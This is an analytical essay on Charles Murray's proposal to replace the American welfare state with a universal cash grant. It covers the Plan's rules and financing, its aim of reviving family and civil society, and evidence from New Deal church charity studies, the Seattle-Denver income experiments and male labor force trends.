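# Charles Murray on work, vocation and civil society under a basic income

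## Murray's plan and his idea of a meaningful life

Charles Murray is an American political scientist and a longtime scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization. He became nationally known with *Losing Ground* (1984), in which he argued that federal welfare programs gave poor people short-term incentives to act in ways that hurt them in the long run. In *In Our Hands* (2006, revised 2016), he proposed abolishing the American welfare state and giving the money to adult citizens in cash. In *Coming Apart* (2012), he argued that white America had split into an upper middle class that still married and worked and a working class that was doing both less and less.

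A basic income is a regular cash payment to every adult, with no work requirement. In its purest form, as Cogan and Heil describe it, everyone gets the same yearly amount unconditionally. A negative income tax, the older idea of the economist Milton Friedman, instead tops up low earnings to a set minimum, so the payment varies with earnings. Murray drafted his own variant of Friedman's idea in the late 1980s, shelved it because he could not make it affordable, and came back to it in 2003. Under the resulting proposal, which he calls "the Plan," everyone receives a payment, as with a basic income, but people who earn well receive less.

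Murray was an unlikely supporter of a basic income. Lawrence Mead, a political scientist who favors work requirements, described how Murray's views changed in *The Check Is in the Mail*, published in First Things. In *Losing Ground*, Murray had wanted welfare abolished. Ten years later, in *The Bell Curve*, a bitterly disputed book on intelligence, he and Richard Herrnstein concluded that the least able might not be able to support themselves and that society should guarantee them an income. Murray says he would still end all redistribution if he had a magic wand. He settles for less because more than 90 percent of the population would reject that solution, and because some people, through no fault of their own, are unlucky in several abilities at once.

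### The rules

In the 2006 version, every citizen outside prison receives $10,000 a year from age 21 until death, deposited monthly in a bank account. Murray (2006), in *A plan to replace the welfare state*, a newspaper essay that condensed the book, reserved $3,000 of this for health care, leaving $7,000 to spend. Recipients can earn up to $25,000, the payback point, and keep the full grant. Above that, they repay part of it through a 20 percent surtax on further earnings, so someone earning $40,000 returns $3,000. The repayment reaches its maximum of $5,000 at earnings of $50,000. Murray counts each person's earnings separately, so a wife without a job gets the full grant however much her husband earns. Children get nothing. Murray (2014), in *Libertarian Charles Murray*, an interview with PBS, said he wanted to keep the government from giving people incentives to have children or not to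 have them.

The 2016 edition raised the grant to $13,000, again with $3,000 for health care, and the payback point to $30,000. Secondary sources disagree about where the payback ends. According to *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019), the grant reaches its floor of $6,500 at earnings of $50,000. The law professor Daniel Hemel, in *Bringing the Basic Income Back to Earth*, puts the end at $60,000. Hemel's figure is more reliable because he was reviewing the revised edition and cites the page. The $50,000 figure probably comes from the 2006 edition.

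| | 2006 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Part reserved for health care | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Payback point | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| Earnings at which the grant stops shrinking | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Smallest grant | $5,000 | $6,500 |

To pay for this, Murray would end Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, food stamps, unemployment insurance, housing aid, student grants, farm subsidies and what he calls corporate welfare. He would keep schools, roads and the postal service. He calculated that in 2002 a grant of $10,000 for each of 202.3 million adults would have cost $2.02 trillion. The surtax would have recovered $283 billion and ending the programs would have saved $1.385 trillion, leaving a gap of $355 billion. He expected that gap to close by 2011 without new taxes, because the cost of the grant would grow by about 1 percent a year, while the Congressional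 Budget Office projected annual growth of 3.6 percent for Social Security and 7.2 percent for Medicare. In 2014 he told PBS that his plan had become cheaper than the existing system when he had projected it would.

### Why the grant must replace everything else

Murray says the first rule is that the grant must replace existing benefits. In Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Charles Murray II* (2016), he said that adding it to them would be unaffordable and a catastrophe. He repeated the condition that year in a *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted by The Washington Times, where he wrote that a guaranteed income as an add-on "will be as destructive as its critics fear."

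Murray wants the grant to replace existing social programs partly because of its cost. *Guaranteed income as a replacement for the welfare state* (Murray, 2008) argues that neither Western Europe nor the United States could fund a large grant except out of existing social budgets. He also thinks that adding a grant to the current system would keep all of that system's defects, including the incentives to game it. Even a country that could afford both would, in his view, get none of the cultural benefit, because he expects relatives, neighbors and charities to take up their old work only when a person in trouble has no government office to go to.

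Much of the burden of this condition would fall on single parents. Hemel considers a parent with two children, for whom the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty line was $24,216 in 2014. Full-time work at the federal minimum wage, after payroll taxes, leaves that parent $10,290 short. Murray's $10,000 in spendable cash does not quite close the gap, and the family would lose its tax credits, food stamps, child care funding and Medicaid. Hemel concludes that the Plan would probably deepen involuntary poverty for such families, although Murray promises to end it. This objection is hard to answer with the Plan's own numbers. When critics say that nobody can live on $10,000, Murray usually replies that people can pool their grants, but a parent alone with two children has nobody in the household to pool with.

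Murray would write the Plan into the Constitution to keep the old programs from returning. His draft amendment forbids federal, state and local governments to set up any program that "provides benefits to some citizens but not to others" and redirects the money to the grant. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative quarterly, objected that this would strip states and towns of their most important functions and remake American federalism, a result at odds with Murray's own criticism of central government.

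Murray acknowledges that his Plan won't be adopted soon. *In Our Hands* opens by asking readers to suspend disbelief, and in a podcast from the Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, he gives the Plan "not a snowball's chance in Hell" of passing in the form he wants. But he thinks something very like it is inevitable eventually, because the country keeps getting richer and, he believes, voters will come to see that governments are bad at handling complicated human needs.

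Murray's promises depend on his plan being adopted without compromise, but any politically possible version would be a compromise. Murray has already said he was willing to give way on medical care, after Kristol suggested that voters regard it as a separate matter. On his 2002 figures, keeping Medicare and Medicaid would cost $522 billion, less than the $607 billion saved by dropping the $3,000 health portion of the grant. But Medicare was the fastest-growing of the big programs he meant to abolish, so keeping it would lose much of the later saving. Two very large bureaucracies would also remain.

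### A different reason for wanting a basic income

People who favor a basic income mostly appeal to poverty, simplicity or freedom. Some want a minimum income for everyone, or protection for workers who lose their jobs to trade and machines. Others would rather have the government run one program than dozens. Libertarians who follow Friedman would prefer that the state provide no welfare, but they regard cash as the least intrusive way to provide it.

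Murray told PBS that saving money was never a big deal and that his real goal was to revive civil society, meaning families, neighborhoods, churches, charities and clubs. *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* classifies Murray as an advocate of simplicity who wants to streamline a messy system. He does make that argument, along with others, but it is not his main motive. He has also offered the left a "grand bargain" in which it gets its spending and gives up the state's power to manage people's lives. His book spends five chapters on retirement, health care, poverty, the underclass and work incentives. In the next part, "The Larger Purpose," he asks readers to put those subjects aside and writes that the real problem of rich countries is how to live meaningful lives "in an age of plenty and security."

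### From survival to the stuff of life

Murray begins his argument with scarcity. For nearly all of history, he writes, people had to be useful members of a community to stay alive, and they had to marry and have children who would look after them in old age. Because death could come at any moment, they also had to give some thought to spiritual matters. They did these things because they had to, but doing them brought deep satisfactions that had nothing to do with survival.

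Then a few countries became rich and safe, and the compulsion went away. Nobody in them needs a spouse, a child, a neighbor or a God to reach old age. Murray says it is now easy to pass through life with some companions and a series of sex partners, have a good time, and die without having done anything significant.

Murray accepts that anyone who thinks life is only about having a good time should want a government that makes this as effortless as possible. His argument is for people who believe life can mean more than that, and who therefore have to ask where the meaning comes from. For the talented and well educated, it may come from a vocation, by which he means work, paid or not, that a person values for itself and tries to do well. In the essay, he says only a "lucky minority" find meaning this way. Everyone else finds it in what he calls the stuff of life: birth and death, growing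 up, raising children, paying the rent, comforting the bereaved, coping with adversity, applauding good conduct and condemning bad.

Murray's main objection to the welfare state starts from the claim that, by nature, people take on responsibilities to the extent that circumstances require them to. If someone else will wash the dishes, for example, we tend to let them. He argues that when governments hired professionals to care for the old, the poor and the sick, ordinary people stopped doing this work and lost the satisfaction it gave them. He describes this loss when he says the welfare state "drains too much of the life from life," and he considers it more serious than the system's waste and failures.

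Murray's account has two causes: wealth removed the need for family, community and faith, and government then took over the tasks that were left. The Plan acts only on the second, since abolishing the agencies would not bring scarcity back. His argument therefore depends on government being the larger cause, and he says in *In Our Hands* that it is. He attributes the decline of marriage, for instance, to the welfare state and not to modernity. His evidence is mainly a comparison with Western Europe, where welfare states are larger, churches emptier and marriage rates lower. But by his own figures the American marriage rate had also fallen by about a quarter since 1970, and Europe differs from America in many ways besides welfare spending. The Claremont Review of Books challenges him with Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early American democracy whom Murray likes to quote. Tocqueville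 also expected an overbearing state and a decline of private associations to arrive together, but he traced the corruption of morals chiefly to democratic individualism. If Tocqueville was right, sending everyone a check and leaving them alone could make matters worse.

The Plan is also awkward for Murray's argument because it is itself a form of security, guaranteed for life. Paying the rent is on his list of things that give life meaning, and the grant helps pay it. His best answer is that the grant is small. One person lives poorly on $10,000, while three who get along have $30,000 between them, so people need each other again, at least for comfort. But wanting a better apartment seems unlikely to bind people together as fear of starvation once did, because it is a much weaker pressure.

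### Happiness, lasting and justified

In *In Pursuit* (1988), Murray had already proposed judging policy by whether it lets people pursue happiness, which he defined as lasting and justified satisfaction with one's life as a whole. *In Our Hands* repeats the definition and credits the idea behind it to Aristotle and Jefferson. "Lasting" excludes brief pleasures such as eating a bowl of popcorn. "Justified" ties happiness to using one's abilities and practicing virtue. By this definition, neither a person permanently high on drugs nor an idle person can be happy. The exclusion of idleness is important to Murray's plan because the plan would pay people whether or not they work.

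In 2006 Murray listed close relationships, vocation and self-respect as the sources of happiness, with money and safety only as preconditions, and named family, community and the workplace as the institutions that supply these sources. *The Happiness of the People* (2009), a lecture at the American Enterprise Institute, names four sources of deep satisfaction: family, community, vocation and faith. This list adds faith to the earlier institutions and replaces the workplace with vocation. The passage reproduced in the blog post *draining life out of life* (2011) broadens the terms further. A community may be scattered geographically and a vocation may be a hobby or a cause, so a person without a job can still have all four.

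These four qualify because they pass Murray's test for deep satisfaction. The satisfaction has to come from something important, it has to have taken a lot of effort, and the person has to have been responsible for the consequences. An extract quoted on the blog Adam Smith, Esq. gives being a good parent, having a good marriage, being a good neighbor and friend, and being really good at something as examples that pass. In Murray's view, help can therefore do harm, because a government that takes the trouble out of raising a child also removes some of the effort and responsibility, and so some of the satisfaction.

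The New Republic's *Charles Murray's Miserable, Happy Americans*, a reply to the lecture, called this "Donner Party Conservatism," after the stranded pioneers who resorted to cannibalism. The label refers to the belief that hardship is good for people, particularly the poor. The article objects that Germans and Swedes also suffer heartbreak, illness and death, and asks why well-off Americans, Murray among them, would be exempt if comfort ruins happiness. The second objection is strong. The first only partly answers Murray, because his complaint is about who does the caring when trouble comes, and a bereaved Swede can still have professionals handle most of what follows.

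The magazine might have questioned the word "justified" more closely. Under Murray's definition, a survey finding that Danes are very satisfied with their lives would not show that they are happy, because their satisfaction may not be justified. This protects his premise from the most obvious evidence against it, but it also means he cannot show that Europeans are unhappy, only that they live in a way he thinks less of. It is easier to check his claims about conduct, such as whether people marry, help their neighbors and find useful work when the agencies are gone and they still receive a check.

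## Family, community and voluntary association

Murray's hope of reviving civil society rests on four claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Americans once met most human needs through dense private networks of relatives, neighbors, churches and charities.
2. Government programs crowded these networks out. Crowding out is the shrinking of private help because government provides the same help.
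3. The networks will come back if the programs end.
4. People close to someone in need help better than an agency does, because they can make demands in return.

Murray told PBS that in 1850 a person in need could turn only to neighbors, friends, the community or a philanthropic agency, and so the country had a rich network of people who responded. In his account, that network lasted until a "bureaucracy downtown" took over. He doesn't expect everyone to start helping again. In his 2006 essay, he wrote that the nation can tolerate plenty of free riders and that nobody would have to become a part-time social worker.

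Church accounts support the first claim up to a point. The economists Gruber and Hungerman (2005), in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out during the Great Depression*, report that American congregations spent more than $150 million in 1926 on projects other than their own upkeep. State and local governments spent about $60 million that year on programs that the Census Bureau counted as charitable. Some of the church money went to foreign missions and denominational headquarters, but private help was clearly large. It may still not have been enough. The historian Alison Collis Greene (2016), in *The real Depression*, writes that her great-grandfather, a feldspar miner, sent two young sisters to an orphanage after the First World War because he couldn't afford to keep them. The orphanage refused a third sister because she was chronically ill, so she stayed in a household that already included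 his wife, children and elderly mother. The family ran out of money even though it was supporting its relatives as Murray wants families to do.

### Church charity under the New Deal

Church charity fell sharply in the 1930s while Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal was expanding public relief. Public relief may have crowded out church charity, but the Depression could also have caused both changes by making churchgoers poorer and the needy more numerous. To separate these explanations, Gruber and Hungerman used the yearbooks of six large Protestant denominations for 1929 to 1939 to calculate how much each spent per member in each state on anything beyond running its churches. They then looked for differences in relief spending that were unrelated to local hardship, and found that states whose representatives had served longer on the House Appropriations Committee received more relief money. When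 the committee's chairman, James Buchanan of Texas, died unexpectedly in 1937, relief spending in Texas fell by 15 percent the next year, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in other states.

Churches gave less where politics brought in more New Deal relief. Each additional dollar of relief reduced church charity by about three cents. This was a drop of about 30 percent, because churches had been spending a little under ten cents for every dollar the New Deal would later spend. Their charitable spending per member averaged $3.27 before 1933 and $2.30 afterward, and Gruber and Hungerman estimate that it would have stayed at $3.24 without the New Deal. The timing fits too, since giving held fairly steady through the worst years of the Depression and dropped only when federal relief began.

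The evidence that public relief displaced church charity strongly supports Murray, but there was relatively little charity to displace. Churches nationwide had been giving about $180 million a year, while New Deal relief averaged $2 billion. According to an article in the magazine Arc, religious leaders of many persuasions backed the New Deal partly because the Depression had weakened their own ability to care for people in need. This could happen even while giving held steady, because the same money had to help more people as unemployment rose.

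Gruber and Hungerman warn that cutting government provision would reduce the total amount of charity unless churches are many times more efficient. Their figure probably understates total crowding out, since it leaves out volunteers, gifts in kind and secular charities. But even if the true effect were five times as large, private giving would replace only 15 cents of each public dollar. Most earlier studies had found no crowding out by government transfers, or even a small increase in giving, though Gruber and Hungerman think those studies failed to separate cause from effect.

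Murray's argument depends on charity growing when government withdraws, and one study examines a case where it did. The 1996 welfare reform took many benefits away from non-citizens. Hungerman (2005), in *Are church and state substitutes?*, used the records of more than 11,000 Presbyterian congregations to compare churches in places with many non-citizens to those in places with few. He estimated that, if other denominations behaved as the Presbyterians did, churches replaced 20 to 38 cents of each dollar the government withdrew. This result is much more encouraging for Murray, but the cut was small and affected only one group, and churches may find it easier to replace a small loss than a whole welfare state.

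Murray would answer that the grant replaces most of the lost money, so charities need only deal with what cash can't fix. This is fair, but much New Deal relief also reached people as money, in wages for relief work, old-age assistance and aid to mothers, and it still displaced church charity. A larger and permanent check might do so too. Churchgoers could stop giving to neighbors who receive $10,000 a year for the same reason some stopped giving in 1933, which was that the government was already looking after the poor.

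He also describes crowding out somewhat differently from the economists. On the Cato Institute podcast in 2016, he said that associations and philanthropy survived the growth of government but moved into fields where government was less active. Gruber and Hungerman found a faint sign of this, a rise in what churches spent on their own operations, but the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. If Murray is right, the voluntary effort still exists and only has to be redirected, though that would take it away from its current uses.

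### Help that comes with demands

Murray's favorite illustration is a man who spends his monthly check on drink with ten days to go before the next one. No government office is left to help him, so he has to ask his girlfriend, his parents, a neighbor or the Salvation Army. They won't let him starve. But he can no longer present himself as a helpless victim, because they know another $800 will soon reach his account, as Murray said on Conversations with Bill Kristol, and they can tell him to get his act together. Murray concedes that one such exchange may not change anything, but he imagines millions of them going on constantly.

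The Adam Smith Institute's *Would a basic income reinvigorate civil society?* distinguishes primary poverty, in which people lack enough to live on however hard they try, from secondary poverty, in which they waste what they have. Cash helps with primary poverty but may worsen secondary poverty, unless Murray is right that friends and charities will step in.

The drinker's relatives have less leverage than Murray suggests. They have given up their strongest threat by promising that he won't starve, and he can spend the next check on drink too. A sister who feeds him every month may be poor herself. Murray also assumes that agencies can't make such demands. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books calls it preposterous to say, as Murray does, that bureaucracies are "morally indifferent" by nature, and points out that the 1996 reform succeeded partly because it let state and local welfare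 offices impose norms. Officials could require a recipient to work and stop her payments if she refused, whereas nobody could stop the drinker's check under the Plan. The people he turns to could only disapprove and withhold their own help.

The reviewer adds that large private charities are bureaucracies too, and that Murray offers slogans instead of comparing them with government ones. The United Way and Catholic Charities, for example, also have downtown offices. This objection weakens the argument for charities more than the argument for relatives and neighbors, who know the man and can see whether he is sober.

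Pooling grants is meant to make cooperation worthwhile before anyone gets into trouble. On the 2006 figures, two adults would have $14,000 a year between them after paying for health care. Murray stresses that everyone has the grant and knows that everyone else has it, so couples, extended families, half a dozen friends or a whole neighborhood can make plans that no one person could afford. He told Kristol that people need only be cooperative enough to persuade somebody to share.

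That requirement excludes some of the people he most wants to reach, such as the drinker, whom friends looking for a third housemate would not choose. The grant also makes it easier for people to live apart. The economist Glen Cain noted in *The Income Maintenance Experiments and the Issues of Marital Stability* that more income can make a wanted divorce or a separate home affordable.

### Fathers, mothers and the Doolittle effect

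Murray uses "Doolittle effect" for the new expectations people place on a man once they know he has an income. The name comes from Alfred Doolittle, the father in *My Fair Lady*, who comes into money and then has to marry. (The Claremont reviewer applies the name to the Plan's work incentives instead.) In Murray's example, a young man gets his girlfriend pregnant. He can't evade child support, because the judge knows where his bank account is, and the people around him begin to expect things of him that they would not have expected of a man with nothing. Murray told Kristol that a DNA test would settle paternity, the judge could take the money directly from the account, and other men would hear about it and think twice. However, the grant starts only at 21, so a teenage father would have no such account for the judge to reach.

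Murray says that under the welfare system, a baby brings an unmarried woman money she would not otherwise have, though he adds that he isn't accusing her of having the baby to get it. Under the Plan, her grant is the same with or without a child, so a baby becomes an expense. She may still want one, but she has to weigh diapers against clothes or more education.

Some evidence suggests that such incentives matter. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash welfare program before 1996, went mostly to single mothers. In *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?*, the economists Cain and Wissoker (1988) found no strong evidence that AFDC broke up marriages, but they accepted that it increased the number of single mothers. A mother would probably lose her benefits if she married, and the checks could help her move out of a household shared with relatives. Lawrence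 Mead, in his First Things review, gives incentives far less weight. He argues that having a child out of wedlock is already deeply against a poor woman's interests, so changing the benefits can make it "only slightly more irrational."

Murray himself has described causes of family decline that the Plan would not address. Ten years after blaming the decline of marriage on the welfare state, he said on Conversations with Bill Kristol that the Sexual Revolution and women's economic independence had changed the rules in ways that no politics could have prevented. If so, ending welfare would remove one discouragement to marriage but leave larger ones in place.

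### The Seattle–Denver experiment

The best-known evidence on guaranteed incomes and marriage comes from a federally funded experiment in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s, the largest of four American tests of a negative income tax. Some couples got a guaranteed income, some got job training and counseling, some got both, and a control group got neither. The guarantee for a family of four ranged from $3,800 to $5,600 a year, when the median American family earned $10,300. Most couples took part for three years and others for five.

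The first results were unexpected. Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan (1980), in *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution*, reported that the guarantee raised the breakup rate among black and white couples but not among Chicano couples. A federal review by the GAO cited interim results showing an increase of about 44 percent, and the final report gave a range of 40 to 60 percent. The finding helped turn Congress against President Carter's plan to extend cash aid to two-parent families.

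Murray also used the experiment in *Losing Ground*, where he asked whether welfare undermines the family and concluded that "it does, and the effect is large." He wrote that researchers had looked for other explanations and none had worked. At the time, he was arguing against guaranteed incomes.

The finding has not held up well. The large increases in breakups came from the five-year plans, which covered fewer than a third of the couples. They were largest under the least generous guarantees, which paid a separated wife no more than AFDC would have. Those guarantees gave couples more money for staying together and nothing extra for parting, so economic theory predicted fewer breakups. Cain and Wissoker reanalyzed the data using every year of the experiment and separated the couples who got only the guarantee from those who also got training. Couples who got only the guarantee had 14 percent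 more breakups than the control group, or roughly 5.7 percent of couples a year against 5 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cain and Wissoker then corrected for couples who had dropped out. A separated wife on the guarantee had good reason to stay in the study because her payments usually rose. A separated wife in the control group had no such reason, so the data missed more of the control group's breakups. After the correction, the 14 percent difference fell below 5 percent.

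The correction relies on guesses about couples nobody could observe. Only about 500 couples got the guarantee alone, too few to rule out a modest effect. Couples who got both the guarantee and training still broke up at least 27 percent more often after the correction, and nobody has a good explanation for why the combination should matter so much. But the economist W. Craig Riddell also rejects the original finding in a later reanalysis. The whole increase came from Seattle, where the groups failed tests of whether they were comparable to begin with.

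Another weakness of the experiment for Murray's purposes is that it enrolled couples who were already together, while his argument is largely about whether people marry at all. Cain showed how this could mislead. If a permanent guarantee led more unwed mothers to marry their children's fathers, and many of these marriages later failed, divorces would rise even though children would spend more of their childhood with both parents.

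The Plan also differs from the Seattle and Denver experiments in that it pays individuals, so marrying or separating would not change anyone's grant. Under the 2006 version, a separated mother of two would have $7,000 to spend, less than even the least generous experimental plan offered after adjusting for inflation, so the money would give her less reason to leave. But the original researchers, Groeneveld and colleagues, suspected that the guarantee mattered because it was easy to get and carried no stigma, not because of the money. A grant that every citizen receives would be even easier to get and carry even less stigma. Murray's case for the Plan is therefore stronger if the critics are right, though that would mean his argument in *Losing Ground* was wrong.

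### Does responsibility create competence?

Mead mainly criticizes what he calls the competence assumption, that poor people will act in their own interest once the incentives are right. He says the middle class responds this way but people at the bottom of society typically do not, and that few of them would stay poor for long if they responded as sensibly as Murray supposes. Mead would rather have government require good behavior. He credits work requirements, stricter policing and tougher child-support collection with part of the fall in crime and unwed pregnancy since the early 1990s.

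Murray accepts that not everyone is competent. He told Kristol that "we all know" some people will smoke or drink their money away, and the drinker's story begins with that failure. The drinker's friends and relatives are supposed to supply the competence he lacks, but Mead's objection then applies to them. Mead argues that today's long-term poor have more serious family problems than the people Victorian charities helped, so a man in trouble may have no steady relative to go to. Murray also told Kristol that working-class communities were "festering" and that local social trust, on which American civic life depends, had declined with growing ethnic diversity. The Plan would do nothing directly to restore that trust.

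Reihan Salam takes the opposite side from Mead. In *Gaining Ground*, a sympathetic review in the Washington Examiner, he reads the Plan as an attempt to restore self-government, meaning that people and communities have real control over their own lives. He links Murray to the social critic Christopher Lasch, who thought that compassion degrades people by making them objects of pity. On this reading, giving the poor a check without conditions treats them as citizens instead of as the wards they would be under Mead's supervision. Salam points out that Americans with far less schooling and free time than people have now built the associations of the early republic. Murray similarly expects competence to grow with use because, he writes, virtue is a habit, and children learn generosity by practicing it as they would a musical instrument.

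This idea is attractive and probably true for many people, but it works less well as an answer to Mead, who writes about the minority for whom practice has already gone wrong. The Claremont reviewer also notes that Tocqueville credited the early republic's health to decentralized government, which drew citizens into public business, rather than to small government. Murray agrees about the history. He told PBS that local government forced the classes to mix and that communities acted on human problems themselves. But his constitutional amendment would forbid a town to run a program for its own poor.

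### Why pilot programs do not test the claim

A basic income pilot gives people money and leaves existing programs in place. In Seattle and Denver the guarantee ran alongside AFDC, and Cain and Wissoker report that many families already on AFDC refused to switch, even for more cash, because they feared losing Medicaid or housing subsidies. A participant who spent his payment on alcohol could still turn to the government for help, so his relatives and the local church had no new reason to step in. Most pilots also pay a scattered sample of households for a few years, so neighbors can't assume that everyone has the money, as the Doolittle effect requires.

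Pilot results therefore do little to confirm or refute Murray's central claim, though they can bear on part of it. Riddell's reanalysis found substantial increases in happiness, marital satisfaction and social activities in Manitoba, where Canada tested a guaranteed income without dismantling its welfare state. This suggests that some of the benefit Murray expects only from replacing the welfare state may come from the money alone.

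Researchers have studied the two halves of his proposal separately. The income experiments gave people cash but kept the agencies, and the 1996 cuts withdrew benefits from immigrants without giving them cash instead. To test the combination, a government would have to close the agencies in a whole community, pay every adult there, and wait long enough for churches and families to adjust. People who fared badly in the meantime would have no other source of help.

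## Work, vocation and the men who left the labor force

Murray expects his grant to improve people's working lives as well as their families and neighborhoods. He hopes more people will find a vocation, by which he means paid or unpaid work that they value for itself and do well. *In Our Hands* gives farmers, cellists, priests and mothers as examples. A few people know their vocation early. Most find it by trial and error, and many never find it in their job, though they may find it in a hobby or community work instead.

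Murray is less clear about how many people this includes. In his 2006 essay, he limited a life centered on vocation to a "lucky minority." He is more hopeful in the book, where he ends the chapter on vocation by claiming that the Plan would do much to give everyone the chance to try different paths that young people from secure families already have. The essay and the book are compatible if most people can find work they like without making it the center of their lives. Trials can look for this more modest benefit by measuring whether people with a grant move into better jobs, train for them or start something of their own.

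### Changing jobs and saving for a dream

Murray thinks people usually reach satisfying work through a series of small improvements, changing employers and often moving house. European workers find this hard, he writes, because strict rules on dismissal make employers reluctant to hire, so people stay in jobs they hate. American workers willing to go a few months without pay may still stay put because they would lose their health insurance and a pension they have not yet fully earned. Under the Plan, they would own their insurance and retirement savings and keep both when they left. Murray also considers a single mother who has obtained cash welfare, housing aid, Medicaid and food stamps in a city with few jobs. It would be foolish for her to move somewhere with more work, because she would have to apply for everything again, whereas under the Plan she would keep her grant when she moved.

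The grant is also supposed to help people build capital. One year's money won't finance much, but a person could save for three or four years, show a bank his savings record and ask for a loan. He might start a business, go to college while supporting a family, or "leave Dubuque and move to Alaska." Murray values the habit of saving even if the venture fails. He thinks failure is a useful part of life, and someone who failed would still receive the grant the next month.

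The Plan would abolish federal student loans and scholarships, including Pell Grants, which in 2005 paid poorer students up to $4,050 a year. The Plan's own grant is larger but starts at age 21. Murray admits that some students from poor families would have to wait for college, and he thinks waiting would do them good.

Much of this argument is about insurance, which a country can make portable without a basic income. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has let Americans buy individual coverage regardless of their health, so fewer workers should now feel trapped in their jobs than when Murray wrote. His argument about savings depends more directly on the cash grant.

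### The cost of quitting

Murray calls the possible effect on work the most serious practical objection to the Plan. He explains that under a simple income floor of $200 a week, a man who takes a 40-hour job paying $250 a week gains only $50, or $1.25 an hour. Murray blames this weak incentive for the number of young people who stopped working in the negative income tax experiments of the 1970s. However, *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) reports a re-analysis that challenges the accepted account of the experiments' effect on working hours.

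The Plan avoids the trap by letting people keep the whole grant up to the payback point. A worker whose pay rises to $26,000 loses only $200 of it. The Claremont Review of Books puts his total income at $35,800, which would fall to $10,000 if he quit. Murray's figures leave out the $3,000 for health care, so his worker would fall from $32,800 to $7,000. Quitting costs $25,800 either way. Murray says the rules lure people into working until they earn too much to stop.

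He also relies on the grant starting at age 21. By then, a typical high school graduate with a full-time job was earning about $20,000 when Murray wrote, so the first grant check would feel like a $7,000 raise. He expects that most people who would live off the grant are already out of the labor force. Those with jobs would mainly turn down overtime, and some college graduates would take a year or two off. A group of friends could pool their grants and surf for the rest of their lives, but he doubts many would, because playing "gets old quickly."

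This arithmetic covers only one way a benefit can discourage work. A benefit that shrinks as earnings rise makes each hour of work pay less, and the high payback point largely prevents that for low earners. But any grant also makes people richer, and richer people can afford more time off. Murray relies on this second effect in his chapter on marriage. He imagines a husband earning $50,000 and a wife earning $25,000, with $5,000 going to day care. Today they would drop from $70,000 to $50,000 if she stayed home. Under the Plan they would drop from $79,000 to $59,000, and he expects many wives in her position to quit. The loss is $20,000 in both cases, but the grant makes it easier to bear.

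Murray predicts that a woman will give up a $25,000 job, and he welcomes this because he counts motherhood as a vocation. But he also predicts that a man will keep a $26,000 job. The main difference between them is that she has someone else's earnings to live on, but a man whose girlfriend or parents work has that too.

### Bringing idle young men back

Murray thinks the grant would push some men who have left the labor force into jobs. In 1999, at the height of a boom, 8 percent of white men and 22 percent of black men aged 16 to 24 who had left school were neither working nor looking for work. He describes one who pays nothing to live with his girlfriend and could earn $1,000 a month. If he took the job today, she would expect him to pay for his food and housing, and he would keep only a few hundred dollars. Under the Plan, she would know that he receives $583 each month and would ask for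 it whether he worked or not. Because he would already be paying his share from the grant, he could keep the full $1,000 from a job.

In his 2008 article, Murray predicted that the grant would raise participation among young men outside the labor force "to an uncertain extent." In the book, he also acknowledges that he has no evidence for guessing how many would respond.

The example depends on the girlfriend continuing to want more from the man. If he hands over his $583 and stays on the couch, he can now reply that he pays his share. The Doolittle effect might lead some people to demand more of him, but others would demand less because he no longer cost them anything.

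### Fishtown

Six years after proposing the Plan, Murray made these men central to *Coming Apart*, in which Fishtown is his name for a statistical group, the white working class. On Conversations with Bill Kristol, he defined that group as households in which nobody has more than a high school education or anything better than a blue-collar job. They make up about 30 percent of the population he studied. At the top, about 20 percent live in households headed by a college graduate in a managerial or professional job.

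Murray summarized the book's figures in a *Wall Street Journal* essay in January 2012. Among white men in their thirties and forties with no more than a high school education, the share outside the labor force rose from 3 percent in 1968 to 12 percent in 2008. Among college graduates, it was still 3 percent. The share of employed Fishtown men who worked fewer than 40 hours a week rose from 10 percent in 1960 to 20 percent in 2008. Murray ended the comparison in March 2008 to exclude the recession.

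The decline extended beyond whites. In 2016 the president's Council of Economic Advisers reported that labor force participation among all men aged 25 to 54 with a high school education or less had fallen from 97 percent in 1964 to 83 percent in 2015. Among male college graduates it had fallen only from 98 to 94 percent.

Murray treats this as a moral loss as well as an economic one. *Coming Apart* names industriousness, the wish to work hard and get ahead, as one of four virtues on which the country was founded, along with honesty, marriage and religion. In his view, it helps people live fulfilling lives and not "merely entertaining" ones. *In Our Hands* draws the same contrast between a meaningful life and whiling away the time. A man without industriousness is unlikely to find a vocation, which Murray thinks takes years of trying and improving.

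### Norms or wages

In the 2012 essay, parts of which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on the blog Econlib, Murray first traces the decline to economic and sexual changes. As women became able to support children without a husband, working-class men lost the status they had earned by supporting families. The sexual revolution let them have sex without marrying. But he says these causes now matter little compared with changes in norms. His evidence is that men kept dropping out of the labor force from 1995 to 2007, when work was easy to find. As a remedy, he wants Americans to restore the stigma and again regard healthy men as bums if they live off girlfriends, relatives or the state instead of working.

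Five years later he told a congressional committee much the same. In *Hearing on the State of Social Capital in America*, Murray (2017) conceded that better wages and more jobs would do some good but argued that the deeper problem was how people learn to be workers and spouses. Some of the people he had read about had lost factory jobs to foreign competition, while others had quit good jobs because they didn't feel like working. He called for a cultural Great Awakening and said he had no policy recommendations, although he had reissued his book on the Plan a year before.

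Employers were hiring in the tight job market, but the jobs may have paid less, relative to other work, than the ones these men's fathers had. The Council of Economic Advisers put most weight on falling demand for less-skilled workers. Men with a high school education earned more than 80 percent as much as college graduates in 1975, but less than 60 percent as much four decades later. If men had simply become less willing to work, employers should have had to offer them higher pay. Murray concedes part of this. He told Kristol that working-class wages had been "pretty stagnant" and that some roofers could no longer make a decent living because contractors hired illegal immigrants for less. He also reported that employers had trouble finding men who would show up on time, which low pay explains less well.

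The explanations based on wages and on norms overlap. Murray says a working man once had status because he supported a family. If his wage can no longer support one, his job brings him less respect, and a norm that depended on that respect will weaken. Falling wages could therefore have started the change in norms, even if Murray is right that norms have since replaced wages as the cause.

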